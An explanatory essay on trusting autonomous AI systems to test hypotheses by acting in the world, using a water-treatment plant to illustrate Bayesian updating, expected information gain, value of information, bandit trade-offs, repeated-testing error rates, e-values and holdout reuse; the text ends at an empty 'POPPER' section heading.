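# Can autonomous AI systems be trusted to test hypotheses by acting in the world?

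## The cycle of hypothesis, test and revision, and what it means to trust it

In autonomous hypothesis testing, a machine proposes explanations, chooses a test, runs it and changes course based on the result, with no person directing each step. A hypothesis is a possible explanation of how some part of the world works, specific enough to predict what an observer will see. Researchers at Stanford University began to automate part of this work in 1965. By the mid-2000s, robot scientists, which combine reasoning software with laboratory robots, had automated the whole cycle in yeast genetics. Systems built on language models, the programs behind chatbots, now attempt everything from choosing the problem to writing the paper, according to a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*.

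*On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, written by the builders of one line of robot scientists, describes a machine that originates hypotheses to explain its observations, devises experiments to test them, runs the experiments, interprets the results and repeats the cycle. A laboratory can stop there because its product is knowledge, but a machine that runs something, such as a factory or a power grid, also has to act on its conclusions, and its actions change the world it observes next.

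A water treatment plant, for example, adds chlorine to kill germs, and a sensor at the outlet measures how much remains in the water. If the reading falls one morning, an automatic controller can start with two hypotheses, that the sensor has failed and the chlorine is normal, or that the sensor works and the chlorine is low. It then needs a test whose result should differ depending on which is true. It could ask a technician to draw a sample by hand and measure it with a separate kit, since reading the same sensor again would not distinguish the two. Once the technician reports a result, the controller adjusts the weight it gives each hypothesis, then raises the dose, orders a new sensor or leaves things alone. New readings come in whatever it does, and it may need new hypotheses to explain them, such as a failing pump.

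The controller's tests can only choose among the hypotheses on its list. If a blocked pipe lets water stand at the sampling point, chlorine will decay there while the supply stays normal, and neither of the controller's hypotheses will be true. Statisticians call this misspecification, and more data may not fix it. Here, every further sample from the same point will make the controller more confident in a false explanation.

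### Bayes' rule at the water plant

When hypotheses have probabilities, Bayes' rule gives an exact way to revise them. A hypothesis's probability before a piece of evidence arrives is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. To calculate the posteriors, we multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability of the actual observation under that hypothesis, and then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

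Suppose sensors at this plant fail fairly often, so that a falling reading means a faulty sensor with probability 0.8 and low chlorine with probability 0.2. A hand sample reads "low" with probability 0.9 if chlorine is low and 0.1 if it is not. The technician draws one, and it reads "low". Multiplying each prior by the probability of that result gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for low chlorine and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a faulty sensor. The probability that chlorine is low is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69. If a second sample also reads "low", the same calculation, starting from 0.69 and 0.31, raises that probability to 0.95.

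| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a "low" sample | After one "low" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor faulty, chlorine normal | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Chlorine low | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

People tend to expect a higher figure than 0.69 from a test that is right nine times in ten. The figure is lower because of the prior: sensor faults are much more common here than low chlorine, so false alarms make up a fair share of all "low" samples. If the first sample had read "normal", the probability of low chlorine would have dropped to about 0.03.

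The step from 0.69 to 0.95 assumes that the outcomes are independent of one another, given the true hypothesis and the choice of experiment. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) states this assumption along with the rule. If a technician measures two samples with the same spoiled reagent, the outcomes are not independent. The second repeats the error of the first and adds almost no information, so the probability should stay near 0.69. A controller that multiplies anyway will report 0.95, and nothing in the arithmetic will reveal the mistake.

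The arithmetic is probably a smaller worry than the numbers that go into it. Filbry and colleagues found that recent language models, allowed to reason at length, computed near-exact posteriors in a simple artificial world where the experimenters supplied the prior and the likelihoods. At a real plant, someone has to estimate the 0.8 from maintenance records and the 0.9 from trials of the test kit, and the posterior can be no more reliable than those estimates.

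### Experiments and consequential decisions

An experiment is an action that a system chooses mainly for what the result will reveal. A consequential decision is an action whose effects matter in themselves and may be costly or impossible to undo. The hand sample is about as pure an experiment as one could want, because it removes a bottle of water and leaves the supply alone. It is also routine: plants can calibrate their on-line sensors against hand samples from the same point at the same time, under the method that Wendelken, Losh and Fair (2009), in *Residual Chlorine in Drinking Water Using an On-Line Chlorine Analyzer*, set out for the US Environmental Protection Agency. (A shared sampling point does mean that the blocked pipe would fool the sensor and the technician alike.)

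Changing the dose is risky because too little disinfectant and too much can both cause harm. The US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) does not allow the disinfectant in water entering the distribution system to stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024) reproduces the upper limit for chlorine, which is 4.0 milligrams per litre. The controller cannot always avoid the decision by shutting off the water. The federal rules permit automatic shut-off as an alternative to backup equipment, but not where the state finds that it would cause unreasonable risk to health or interfere with fire protection.

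Now suppose the controller adds chlorine and watches the reading. This is an experiment, because a working sensor will respond and one stuck at a single value will not. It is also a consequential decision, because people will drink the water. On the prior above, there is a 0.8 chance that the supply already had enough chlorine and that the test raises it higher than necessary. The test may also fail to show which hypothesis is true, because the reading from a sensor that is too low by a constant amount will rise with the dose just as a working sensor's does.

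A sample's expected information gain is how much it should reduce the controller's uncertainty, and its value of information is how much it should improve the eventual choice of dose. These are separate quantities, and a sensible controller needs both. The hand sample looks better on both, but taking it uses up some of the four hours available.

### What does the testing

A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from each action in each situation, such as how far and how soon the outlet reading will rise after a given increase in the dose. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for any history of observations. A controller can have a policy without an explicit world model. If its policy is "if the reading falls below this line, add that much chlorine", an inspector will find no hypotheses about the plant to check.

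A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. The program around the model, called the scaffold, formats the prompts, routes the tool calls and keeps the history. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, treat the agent's policy as a joint product of the model and the scaffold, and count the tools as part of the outside world. The trace is the full record of one run, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. If such an agent holds a hypothesis about the chlorine, the trace may contain a sentence stating it, but it usually won't include a probability or mark where one changed.

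### Two kinds of trust

A system can earn trust in its conclusions without earning trust to act, and vice versa. Trusting its conclusions means believing that the evidence justifies them, which requires that the system considered the serious alternatives, ran tests that could tell them apart, and changed its confidence about as much as the results warranted. Trusting it to act means believing that the consequences are acceptable, both when it acts to reach a conclusion and when it acts on one.

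A controller might stop the chlorine pump for several hours to see whether the sensor's reading falls with the chlorine level. If it does, the sensor works, and the controller has excellent grounds for concluding so. But the test would still be intolerable, because the town would be drinking badly disinfected water in the meantime.

For the reverse case, suppose that leaving underdosed water uncorrected is ten times as bad as adding a modest, unnecessary dose. Adding the dose is then the better choice whenever the probability of low chlorine exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. The prior of 0.2 is already above that threshold before anyone draws a sample. So a controller that concludes from the prior alone that chlorine is low, and adds a small, capped dose, acts acceptably even though its conclusion is unwarranted and quite likely false.

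In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) had a language-model agent investigate which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favors, and why. Every experiment was a calculation, so a bad one wasted some computing time but harmed nobody. The agent ended one task with a general rule, which it assigned a probability of 0.97. Takahara and Mizoguchi caution that the rule describes the computer model and has yet to be checked against real materials. One can therefore be comfortable letting this agent run without accepting its conclusions about real crystals.

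*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, says that autonomous agents make it harder to see what happened, verify the results and determine who is responsible. Seeing what happened and verifying the results mainly help establish whether a conclusion is warranted. Responsibility is mostly about consequences, and good evidence for a conclusion doesn't settle who is responsible for them.

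### DENDRAL and the visible process

It was once easier to check whether a hypothesis was warranted, and DENDRAL is the standard example. The project began at Stanford in 1965, when the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wanted a scientific problem they could use to study how hypotheses form, and chose the structure of molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks a substance into charged fragments and sorts them by mass, and a chemist works back from the fragments to the molecule. Lederberg's *How DENDRAL was conceived and born* gives the example of ethanol and methyl ether, which contain the same atoms and have exactly the same mass, so only the fragments distinguish them.

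DENDRAL worked in three stages, according to its makers' retrospective, *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993). A planning program used the data to set constraints on the answer. A generator then listed every arrangement of the atoms that met the constraints, without duplicates. Finally, a testing program predicted each candidate's spectrum and compared it with the measured one. In a demonstration of the generator, a chemist entered the formula C12H14O and constraints such as "no methyl groups". The program first produced 18 skeletons in which single symbols stood for groups of atoms. As it spelled the groups out, the 18 became 29 and then 47 structures. A chemist who doubted the rule against methyl groups could remove it, run the program again and see which structures the rule had excluded.

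The team had proved the generator complete, and the program rejected a candidate only for a reason that somebody had written down, so a sceptic could check the reasons one at a time. The rules could still be wrong, and the theory of fragmentation was only partial, but an expert could find the errors. When the team showed an early version to the chemist Carl Djerassi, he saw how much knowledge it lacked, and the team turned to adding what he and his colleagues knew.

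Ríos-García and colleagues write that DENDRAL showed its reasoning at every step, which is mostly fair. Lindsay and colleagues expected the programs to keep a record of conclusions, a log of the dialogue with the chemist and a trace of the reasoning. But Lindsay and colleagues did not provide interactive explanations, and they concede that they explored only some ways of keeping helpful records. DENDRAL also covered only the middle of the cycle. Chemists supplied the spectrum and decided what to do with the answer, so the question of whether to let the program act hardly came up.

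The robot scientists added physical experiments and still recorded everything. Recent systems often have not kept such complete records. Ding and colleagues examined 24 autonomous research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. The gap is wide, although the sample is small and skewed towards machine-learning research.

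Publishing traces would be of limited help because a trace is mostly free text. Takahara and Mizoguchi therefore made their agent keep a registry in which every hypothesis has a probability and a permanent history. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check, and it can record a verdict of "supported" only at 0.8 or above and "refuted" only at 0.2 or below. By that standard, the water plant's first sample, at 0.69, would be inconclusive, but the second would be enough for a verdict. The registry restores part of what DENDRAL had, but DENDRAL's fixed rules determined which candidates survived, whereas the registry's verdicts rest on the agent's own interpretation of the evidence. Readers can see each change in probability but must still judge whether the evidence justified it.

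Ríos-García and colleagues argue that an agent's process matters even when its answer is right, because a correct answer reached while ignoring contrary evidence is no assurance that the agent will get the next problem right. In 68% of the traces they studied, agents ignored some of their evidence. The process matters less in fields where results can be checked independently. Ding and colleagues point to formal mathematics, where proof-checking software accepts or rejects an argument regardless of how it was found. Where such a checker exists, a visible process is helpful but not essential. The water plant and most of empirical science have no such checker, so the case for inspecting the process is much stronger there.

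### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can establish that a learner will find the truth, or will rarely err, in every world that meets the theorem's assumptions, but not that a particular plant or laboratory meets them. In controlled tests of language-model agents, researchers hide a known answer and measure how well the agent's conclusions follow from what it observed. Little is at stake in most of these tests, so they are better evidence of whether an agent's conclusions are warranted than of whether its actions are acceptable. Automated laboratories and research agents produce claims that other scientists can try to reproduce, and their physical experiments use up materials and can go wrong in ways that a simulation leaves out. Systems that operate among people provide the most direct evidence of how learning by acting affects those people, though it is often hard to know what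 would have happened without the system.

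## How a learner chooses what to test

The water plant's controller had one obvious test, the hand sample. Many learners have thousands of possible tests and can run only a few. Active learning is the study of learners that pick their own questions. Such a learner starts with a pool of cases whose labels (the right answers) are hidden, and each label it requests counts against a limit. In good conditions it needs far fewer labels than a learner that takes cases at random.

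### Finding a cut-off

Suppose a water main has 1,000 hydrants along it. Chlorine decays as the water travels, so every hydrant up to some point has enough and every hydrant beyond it has too little. A technician could find that point by sampling all 1,000 hydrants, but starting in the middle and halving the remaining stretch each time takes only ten samples. If hydrant 500 has enough chlorine, so do the 499 before it, and the next sample should come from around hydrant 750. In general, n hydrants take about log2(n) samples. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives a larger example, in which about 20 labels (the equivalent of chlorine samples) are enough instead of a million.

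The same saving holds for a target accuracy. A learner that takes labelled cases at random needs roughly 1/ε of them to find a cut-off that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of cases, while binary search needs about log2(1/ε). *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) warns that gains this large usually appear only with fairly simple hypotheses and favourable noise.

The gain disappears if a closed valve holds water still beside ten neighbouring hydrants and only those ten read low. Good readings at both ends of the main then don't show where the bad stretch is, so the technician can't use them to halve the search area. The technician may have to sample every tenth hydrant, up to 100 samples, before finding a low reading. Binary search becomes useful again only after that, for finding the two edges of the stretch.

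Noise also reduces the saving in labels. If the best available hypothesis is wrong in a fraction ν of cases, there are problems in which any active learner needs on the order of dν²/ε² labels to get within ε of that error rate, where d measures how rich the set of hypotheses is. For random sampling, Dasgupta gives dν/ε². The ratio of the two is ν, so if the best hypothesis is wrong in 10% of cases, the active learner still needs about a tenth as many labels as one that samples at random.

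### Uncertainty sampling

Most hypotheses are more complicated than a cut-off on a line, and for these practitioners often use a rule of thumb called uncertainty sampling. The learner labels a few cases at random and fits a classifier to them. It then obtains the label of whichever case lies closest to the classifier's boundary, refits, and repeats. This takes little computation and often works well, but it can fail in a way that further labels never correct.

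Dasgupta gives an example of a learner that always asks for the label of the unlabelled point nearest its current cut-off. The points lie in four clusters along a line, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases from left to right. The first cluster is all minus, the second is all plus, the third is minus in its left half and plus in its right, and the fourth is all plus. The learner can choose only a cut-off, with minus to the left and plus to the right, so none of its hypotheses is exactly true (a mild case of misspecification). The first few random labels will probably come from the two large clusters, which puts the cut-off near the middle of the line, in the third cluster. Every point the learner then asks about is also in the third cluster. It settles on a cut-off that gets the whole second cluster wrong, an error of 5%, although a cut-off just to the left of that cluster would have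 an error of only 2.5%. No number of further labels would help, because the learner never asks about the second cluster, where it is confidently wrong.

One remedy is for the learner to keep every hypothesis consistent with the labels so far and request a label for any case that two of them classify differently. After the first random labels, the remaining cut-offs range from one large cluster to the other. They classify the second cluster differently, so the learner requests labels there. With noisy labels, it has to keep every hypothesis whose error is within a margin of the best one's, but Dasgupta reports that this strategy can still retain the exponential saving when the noise is small.

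A second remedy leaves the choice of cases alone and corrects for it afterwards. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, weight each label to undo the sampling bias. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights for a learner that draws M cases from a fixed pool of N. If it picked its m-th case with probability q, that case's error counts with weight

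v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If the learner picks purely at random, each remaining case has probability q = 1/(N − m + 1) of being picked, and every weight is 1. A case with half that chance gets a weight of nearly 2 if the learner labels only a small part of the pool. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the error on the whole population. An unweighted average over cases the learner chose is generally biased, so its accuracy on those cases is not a reliable estimate of its accuracy in the field.

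The weights cannot correct for cases that had no chance of selection, such as those in Dasgupta's second cluster under strict uncertainty sampling, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some fraction of the time. They also found that removing the bias helped linear regression, where each point shifts the whole fitted line, but could harm neural networks during training. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that this harm can occur because seeking out hard cases makes a learner overestimate its error, which partly offsets the underestimate caused by overfitting.

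### Expected information gain

Uncertainty sampling can also waste tests on cases that are uncertain only because their outcomes are random. For example, a learner would keep returning to a sampling point where air bubbles make the readings fluctuate. Bayesian experimental design avoids this by scoring each experiment on how much its result should reveal about the hypotheses.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, based the score on Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the entropy. For hypotheses with probabilities p, the entropy H is the sum of −p × log2(p), in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Write θ for the true hypothesis, ξ for the experiment and y for its result. The expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

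EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | ξ, y)].

E_y means an average over the possible results, weighted by their predicted probabilities. At the water plant, the prior of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The hand sample will read "low" with probability 0.26, in which case the probability of low chlorine becomes 0.69 and the entropy 0.89 bits. It will read "normal" with probability 0.74, in which case the probability of low chlorine becomes 0.03 and the entropy 0.18 bits. The average entropy is 0.26 × 0.89 + 0.74 × 0.18 = 0.36 bits, so the expected gain is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits. A "low" result would leave the controller less certain than before, because it moves a fairly confident prior towards an even split, but the average entropy cannot be higher than the prior entropy.

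An equivalent form, which *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) credits to Houlsby and colleagues in 2011, measures the uncertainty in the result instead:

EIG(ξ) = H[p(y | ξ)] − E_θ H[p(y | ξ, θ)].

The first term is how unpredictable the result is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew which hypothesis was true. For the hand sample, the two possible results have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.74, so the first term is 0.83 bits. The kit errs one time in ten whichever hypothesis is true, so the second term is 0.47 bits, and the difference is again 0.36 bits. The bubbly sampling point scores close to zero because nearly all of its unpredictability is noise. This form is easier to compute when there are many hypotheses but only a few possible results.

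After each result, the learner updates its probabilities and scores the experiments again. Filbry and colleagues, who let language models choose the experiments in such a loop, point out that an error in one update affects the choice of the next experiment.

### What a test is worth to a decision

Lindley offered his measure for experiments whose object "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The controller does have to reach a decision. Ronald Howard's work of 1966 on the value of information gives the quantity it needs, which is the expected cost of the best action chosen now minus the expected cost of the best action chosen after seeing the result:

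VOI(ξ) = min_a E[c(a, θ)] − E_y min_a E[c(a, θ) | ξ, y].

Here c(a, θ) is the cost of action a when θ is true. The earlier ten-to-one costs can be set at 100 for leaving the dose alone when chlorine is low, 10 for raising it when chlorine is not low, and 0 for acting correctly. Without a test, raising the dose is better, with an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 0.2 × 100 = 20 for leaving it alone. If the hand sample reads "low", raising the dose is better, with an expected cost of 3.1. If it reads "normal", leaving the dose alone is better, with an expected cost of 2.7. These readings have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.74, so the expected cost with the sample is 2.8. The sample is therefore worth 8 − 2.8 = 5.2, before subtracting the cost of taking it. A perfect test would be worth 8, the most any test could be worth.

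Suppose that four makers supply these sensors in equal numbers, that their sensors fail equally often, and that nobody remembers which maker's sensor is installed at the outlet. Reading the nameplate would identify one of four equally likely makers, which gives 2 bits of information, over five times as much as the hand sample. But this information wouldn't help with the decision, because the controller would do the same thing whichever name it found.

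A designer could exclude the nameplate by counting only information about the chlorine, but this measure can still favor a test that won't change the decision. Suppose the controller can take a second, independent hand sample. If the first read "low", the second has an expected gain of 0.46 bits about the chlorine, more than the first had. But a "normal" second reading would only bring the probability of low chlorine back to 0.2, still above the 0.09 threshold for raising the dose. The sample is worth nothing because the controller will raise the dose either way. If the first read "normal", the second has an expected gain of only 0.07 bits, but it is worth 1.5 because a "low" reading would reverse the decision.

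| Test | Expected information gain (bits) | Value to the dosing decision |
|---|---|---|
| First hand sample | 0.36 | 5.2 |
| Second sample, after a "low" | 0.46 | 0 |
| Second sample, after a "normal" | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| Reading the maker's name | 2 | 0 |

The first gap between learning and deciding is that the most informative experiment may not be the most useful one for the decision. A system can choose its experiments perfectly by Lindley's measure, reach well-founded conclusions, and still use part of its four hours on a sample that cannot change what it does.

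### Designing tests for the decision

The natural response is to score experiments by the quality of the decisions they lead to. The idea is old, but the score is hard to compute. For each candidate experiment, the designer has to consider every possible result, work out the posterior it would produce, and find the best action under that posterior. When experiments are planned in sequence, the number of cases multiplies with each added experiment.

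Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *Action-BED*, found a way around the inner calculations. They train two neural networks together. The design network reads the results so far and picks the next experiment, and the action network reads the full history and picks the final action. Training repeats five steps:

1. The program draws a true state of the world from the prior.
2. The design network picks an experiment, a simulator produces a result, and this continues for a fixed number of rounds.
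3. The action network reads the whole history and chooses an action.
4. The program calculates the loss from that action, which it can do because it drew the true state itself.
5. It averages the loss over many such runs and adjusts both networks slightly to reduce it.

The method searches for the best rule for choosing an action from the history, which gives the same answer as searching for the best action after each possible history. Searching for the rule needs only simulated runs, so the method never has to compute a posterior. It does need a simulator, usually one that lets the program calculate how a small change in a design would alter the loss.

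Rossa and colleagues also prove that information gain is a special case of this approach. It is the right score for a learner whose final action is to announce a probability for every hypothesis, and whose loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. A system that maximises information gain is therefore optimising for a particular decision, but one that a plant operator is unlikely to face.

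The clearest results come from a simulated pendulum, where the learner applies 50 small twists to estimate three unknown physical quantities. When some quantities mattered more than others, Action-BED reached a weighted error of 0.0035, compared with 0.0044 for deep adaptive design (DAD), an earlier method that trains its design network to maximise information gain. Both methods had an action network trained on the same weighted error. Action-BED made better estimates even though DAD gathered more information, at least 3.82 on the paper's scale compared with at most 3.36 for Action-BED.

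In another task, the learner had to recognise a handwritten digit after seeing five small patches of it. DAD chose patches that were informative about the whole image and reached 81.8% accuracy on new images, while Action-BED reached 97.4%. A method related to DAD, which its designer had set to seek information about the digit's identity instead, closed most of that gap by reaching 95.1%.

Action-BED did worse than ALINE, a larger method, at locating two hidden sources from 30 measurements. ALINE's squared error was less than half as large (0.0021 against 0.0055), though it used about two and a half times as much computing. When Rossa and colleagues trained Action-BED on a different loss for that task, it gathered more information than the methods trained to maximize it, so some of its advantage must come from being easier to train rather than from targeting the decision. All these tests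 used the same simulator the networks were trained in, so they don't show how the methods perform when the simulator is wrong.

In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) judged experiments by how well they served the decision to be made. They report that this made the range of nearly optimal experiments much wider in problems that included epidemic management and drug dosing. A system with many about equally good tests to choose from can pick the safest.

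Choosing tests to inform a single decision has drawbacks. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022), a paper on inspecting structures for damage, warns that queries chosen this way are more prone to sampling bias than those in ordinary active learning. The resulting data may be poorly suited to the next decision. The networks in Action-BED were similarly specialised, and performance fell substantially when Rossa and colleagues paired an action network with a design network from another training run.

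The person who acts on a test's result may also not be the person who designed the test. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Rainforth, 2026) judges an experiment by the expected loss when someone else applies their own decision rule to the data. Suppose the plant's operator raises the dose unless two samples in a row read "normal". A single sample cannot change what this operator does, so its value falls from 5.2 to zero. Two samples together have a value of 6.3.

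### When learning and earning compete

A hand sample does the town no harm, but often the only way to find out how well an action works is to take it. *Active Inference with People* (2026) notes that always giving the treatment that currently looks best generally fails to explore alternatives that might be better. Mathematicians study this problem as the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. There are K options, and each try of option i gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown average μ_i. The highest of these averages is μ*.

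Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, distinguish two ways to judge the learner. Let I_t be the option it tries in round t, and J_n the option it recommends after n rounds. Its cumulative regret, R_n = Σ(μ* − μ_{I_t}), is the total mean reward it lost by trying options other than the best one. Its simple regret, r_n = μ* − μ_{J_n}, is the difference in mean reward between the best option and the one it recommends. In a drug trial for a severe disease, the patients in the trial bear the cumulative regret. A cosmetics company testing creams before launch cares mainly about the simple regret of the cream it chooses to sell.

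One might hope that a learner good at the first would be good at the second, but beyond a point the two conflict. Suppose a learner guarantees, for all options that simply succeed or fail, that its expected cumulative regret stays below a constant times some function ε(n). Then for any three or more such options with different success rates, none of them certain to succeed, some ordering of the options gives

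E[r_n] ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D·ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the options. (The ordering matters because a learner that always picks the first option is sometimes right by luck.) A smaller ε(n) makes the right-hand side larger, so a tighter guarantee on losses during learning forces a worse guarantee on the final recommendation.

The best achievable ε(n) is the logarithm of n, which makes the bound a constant times n^(−D). A learner that divides its tries evenly among the options has an error that shrinks exponentially, like e^(−γn) for some constant γ. If that error is one in a thousand, doubling the number of tries reduces it to about one in a million, but only divides n^(−D) by 2^D. However, the learner's cumulative regret grows in proportion to n because it never stops trying the bad options.

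A learner that keeps its losses logarithmic sometimes drops the best option after an unlucky streak and recommends another. To limit its losses, it has to abandon poor-looking options after few tries, say about ln(n) tries in n rounds, which is 7 in a thousand rounds and 14 in a million. If the best option succeeds half the time, it will fail 7 times in a row with probability 1/128, and 14 times with probability 1/16,384. During such a streak it looks just like an option that never works. The learner can't keep checking, because if the option really never worked, the extra tries would make its losses grow faster than logarithmically. With an even split among three options, each gets 333 tries in a thousand rounds, and the best option would practically never fail all of them.

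Bubeck and colleagues caution that the result applies when the number of tries is large. In their simulations with 20 options and a moderate number of tries, the learner that limited its losses also made better recommendations, because it soon concentrated on the few options still in contention, while the learner that split its tries evenly wasted most of them on the rest. A water plant that can try a new dosing schedule only a few dozen times may never reach the point where limiting losses leads to worse recommendations.

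In *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021) prove that no algorithm can be optimal at both minimising regret and identifying the best arm when the number of rounds is fixed in advance. They also give an algorithm with an adjustable setting that moves between the two goals. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) lets the experiment end early and minimises c times its length plus the regret, where c is the weight given to each extra round. As c approaches zero, the procedure keeps regret as low as possible but takes longer, while a very large c produces the shortest experiment whatever the regret. Somebody has to choose c, and for a town's water that means weighing another day of not knowing the right dose against a day of giving some people the wrong one.

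## What happens to error rates when tests are repeated

A learner that picks its tests well can still reach false conclusions by running too many of them. Statisticians usually state the risk of error for a single test. The test starts from a null hypothesis that there is no effect, for example that a new dosing schedule leaves the chlorine at the outlet unchanged. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An analyst who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less will mistakenly reject it in 5% of the cases where it is true.

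Suppose a machine runs independent tests of twenty schedules, none of which has any effect, using a significance threshold of 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all twenty do is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The machine therefore has a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Lowering the threshold to 0.0025 per test brings the chance of any false positive just below 5%, but it also makes real effects harder to detect.

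A larger share of discoveries is false when few of the hypotheses tested are true. If a system tests 1,000 hypotheses of which 20 are true, and its tests detect 80% of real effects and have a 5% false positive rate, it will find 16 real effects and about 49 false positives. About three quarters of its discoveries are then false, even though each test was sound.

### Stopping at the first significant result

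A machine can also test one hypothesis repeatedly as data come in. If it checks the p-value after every batch and stops as soon as the value drops below 0.05, each check adds another chance of a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect for binomial, normal and exponential data in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). With normal data and equally spaced checks, the false-positive rate is about 8% for two checks, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred. The rate approaches 100% as the number of checks grows, so a machine that keeps testing long enough can reject any true null hypothesis.

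If the number of checks is known in advance, a stricter threshold at each check can keep the overall error rate down. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's figure that, with ten checks, a threshold of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall rate at 5%. This method suits a clinical trial with a fixed protocol better than a machine that keeps testing for as long as it runs.

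### E-values

An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis and stays valid whenever testing stops. Suppose a machine is testing whether a coin is fair, against the rival hypothesis that it lands heads 70% of the time. The machine starts with a score of 1. After each toss, it multiplies the score by the probability of that outcome under the rival hypothesis, divided by its probability for a fair coin. The multiplier is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for a head and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a tail. The machine rejects "fair" if the score ever reaches 20. After 14 heads and 3 tails, the score is 1.4^14 × 0.6^3 = 24, so the machine rejects.

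A gambling example shows why testing can stop at any time. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on a fair coin, where each toss multiplies the money by 1.4 or 0.6. Those two numbers average 1, so a toss leaves the gambler's expected money unchanged, and no rule for when to quit can raise it above $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than 1/20, a large group of gamblers who each quit at $20 would be expected to average more than $1, even if everyone who fell short lost everything. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1/20. Ville's inequality states the general result: if the score can't go below zero and its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 for every stopping rule, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

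This freedom makes the evidence from the same tosses weaker. An analyst who had committed to exactly 17 tosses would get a p-value of 0.006 for 14 or more heads, whereas a score of 24 only guarantees an error rate of at most 1/24, or about 0.04. The choice of rival also affects how soon the machine rejects "fair", and whether it does so at all. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, the machine needs roughly 40 tosses on average to reject "fair". If it lands heads 55% of the time, the score tends to shrink, and the machine will reject "fair" at most about one time in five, however long it goes on.

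### When the data suggest the hypothesis

E-values control the error rate however many times a system checks new data, but not when the system tests a hypothesis on the same data that suggested the hypothesis. Statisticians call this reuse of data adaptive data analysis.

Suppose a machine has records of 100 days, half of them with low chlorine, and 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each day that are random coin flips. For each fact, the machine counts "yes" as a vote for low chlorine and "no" as a vote against if that matches the records on more than half the days. Otherwise, it reverses the votes. Used this way, each fact is right on about 54 of the 100 days. A majority vote of all 1,000 is right on about 99 of them, but on new days it would be right only half the time.

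The p-value for 99 correct days out of 100 is about 10^−28, and a Bonferroni correction for 1,001 tests barely changes it. The correction assumes that somebody fixed the hypotheses before seeing the data. Here the machine used the data to choose the final rule from 2^1000 possible ones, and it tested only that one.

The usual safeguard is to set aside some of the data (the holdout) and test the final rule on it once. But a machine that checks its rule on the holdout, revises it and checks again will gradually fit the rule to the holdout as well. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse the holdout. The analyst can see all of the training data but can query the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks how often a rule is right, for example, the program calculates the answer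 on both sets. If the two answers roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the program stops answering queries.

The noise gives the holdout a property called differential privacy, which means that changing any one record would barely alter the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't learn the accidents of particular days, which the vote of 1,000 facts exploited. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) emphasizes that further processing of the answers can't undo this protection, and that the loss of protection over a series of answers can be bounded.

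Good guesses don't use up the budget, which is reduced only by rules that looked better or worse in training than they do on the holdout. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The method also requires that the analyst have no other access to the holdout, which may not hold for an agent that can open files.

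### POPPER

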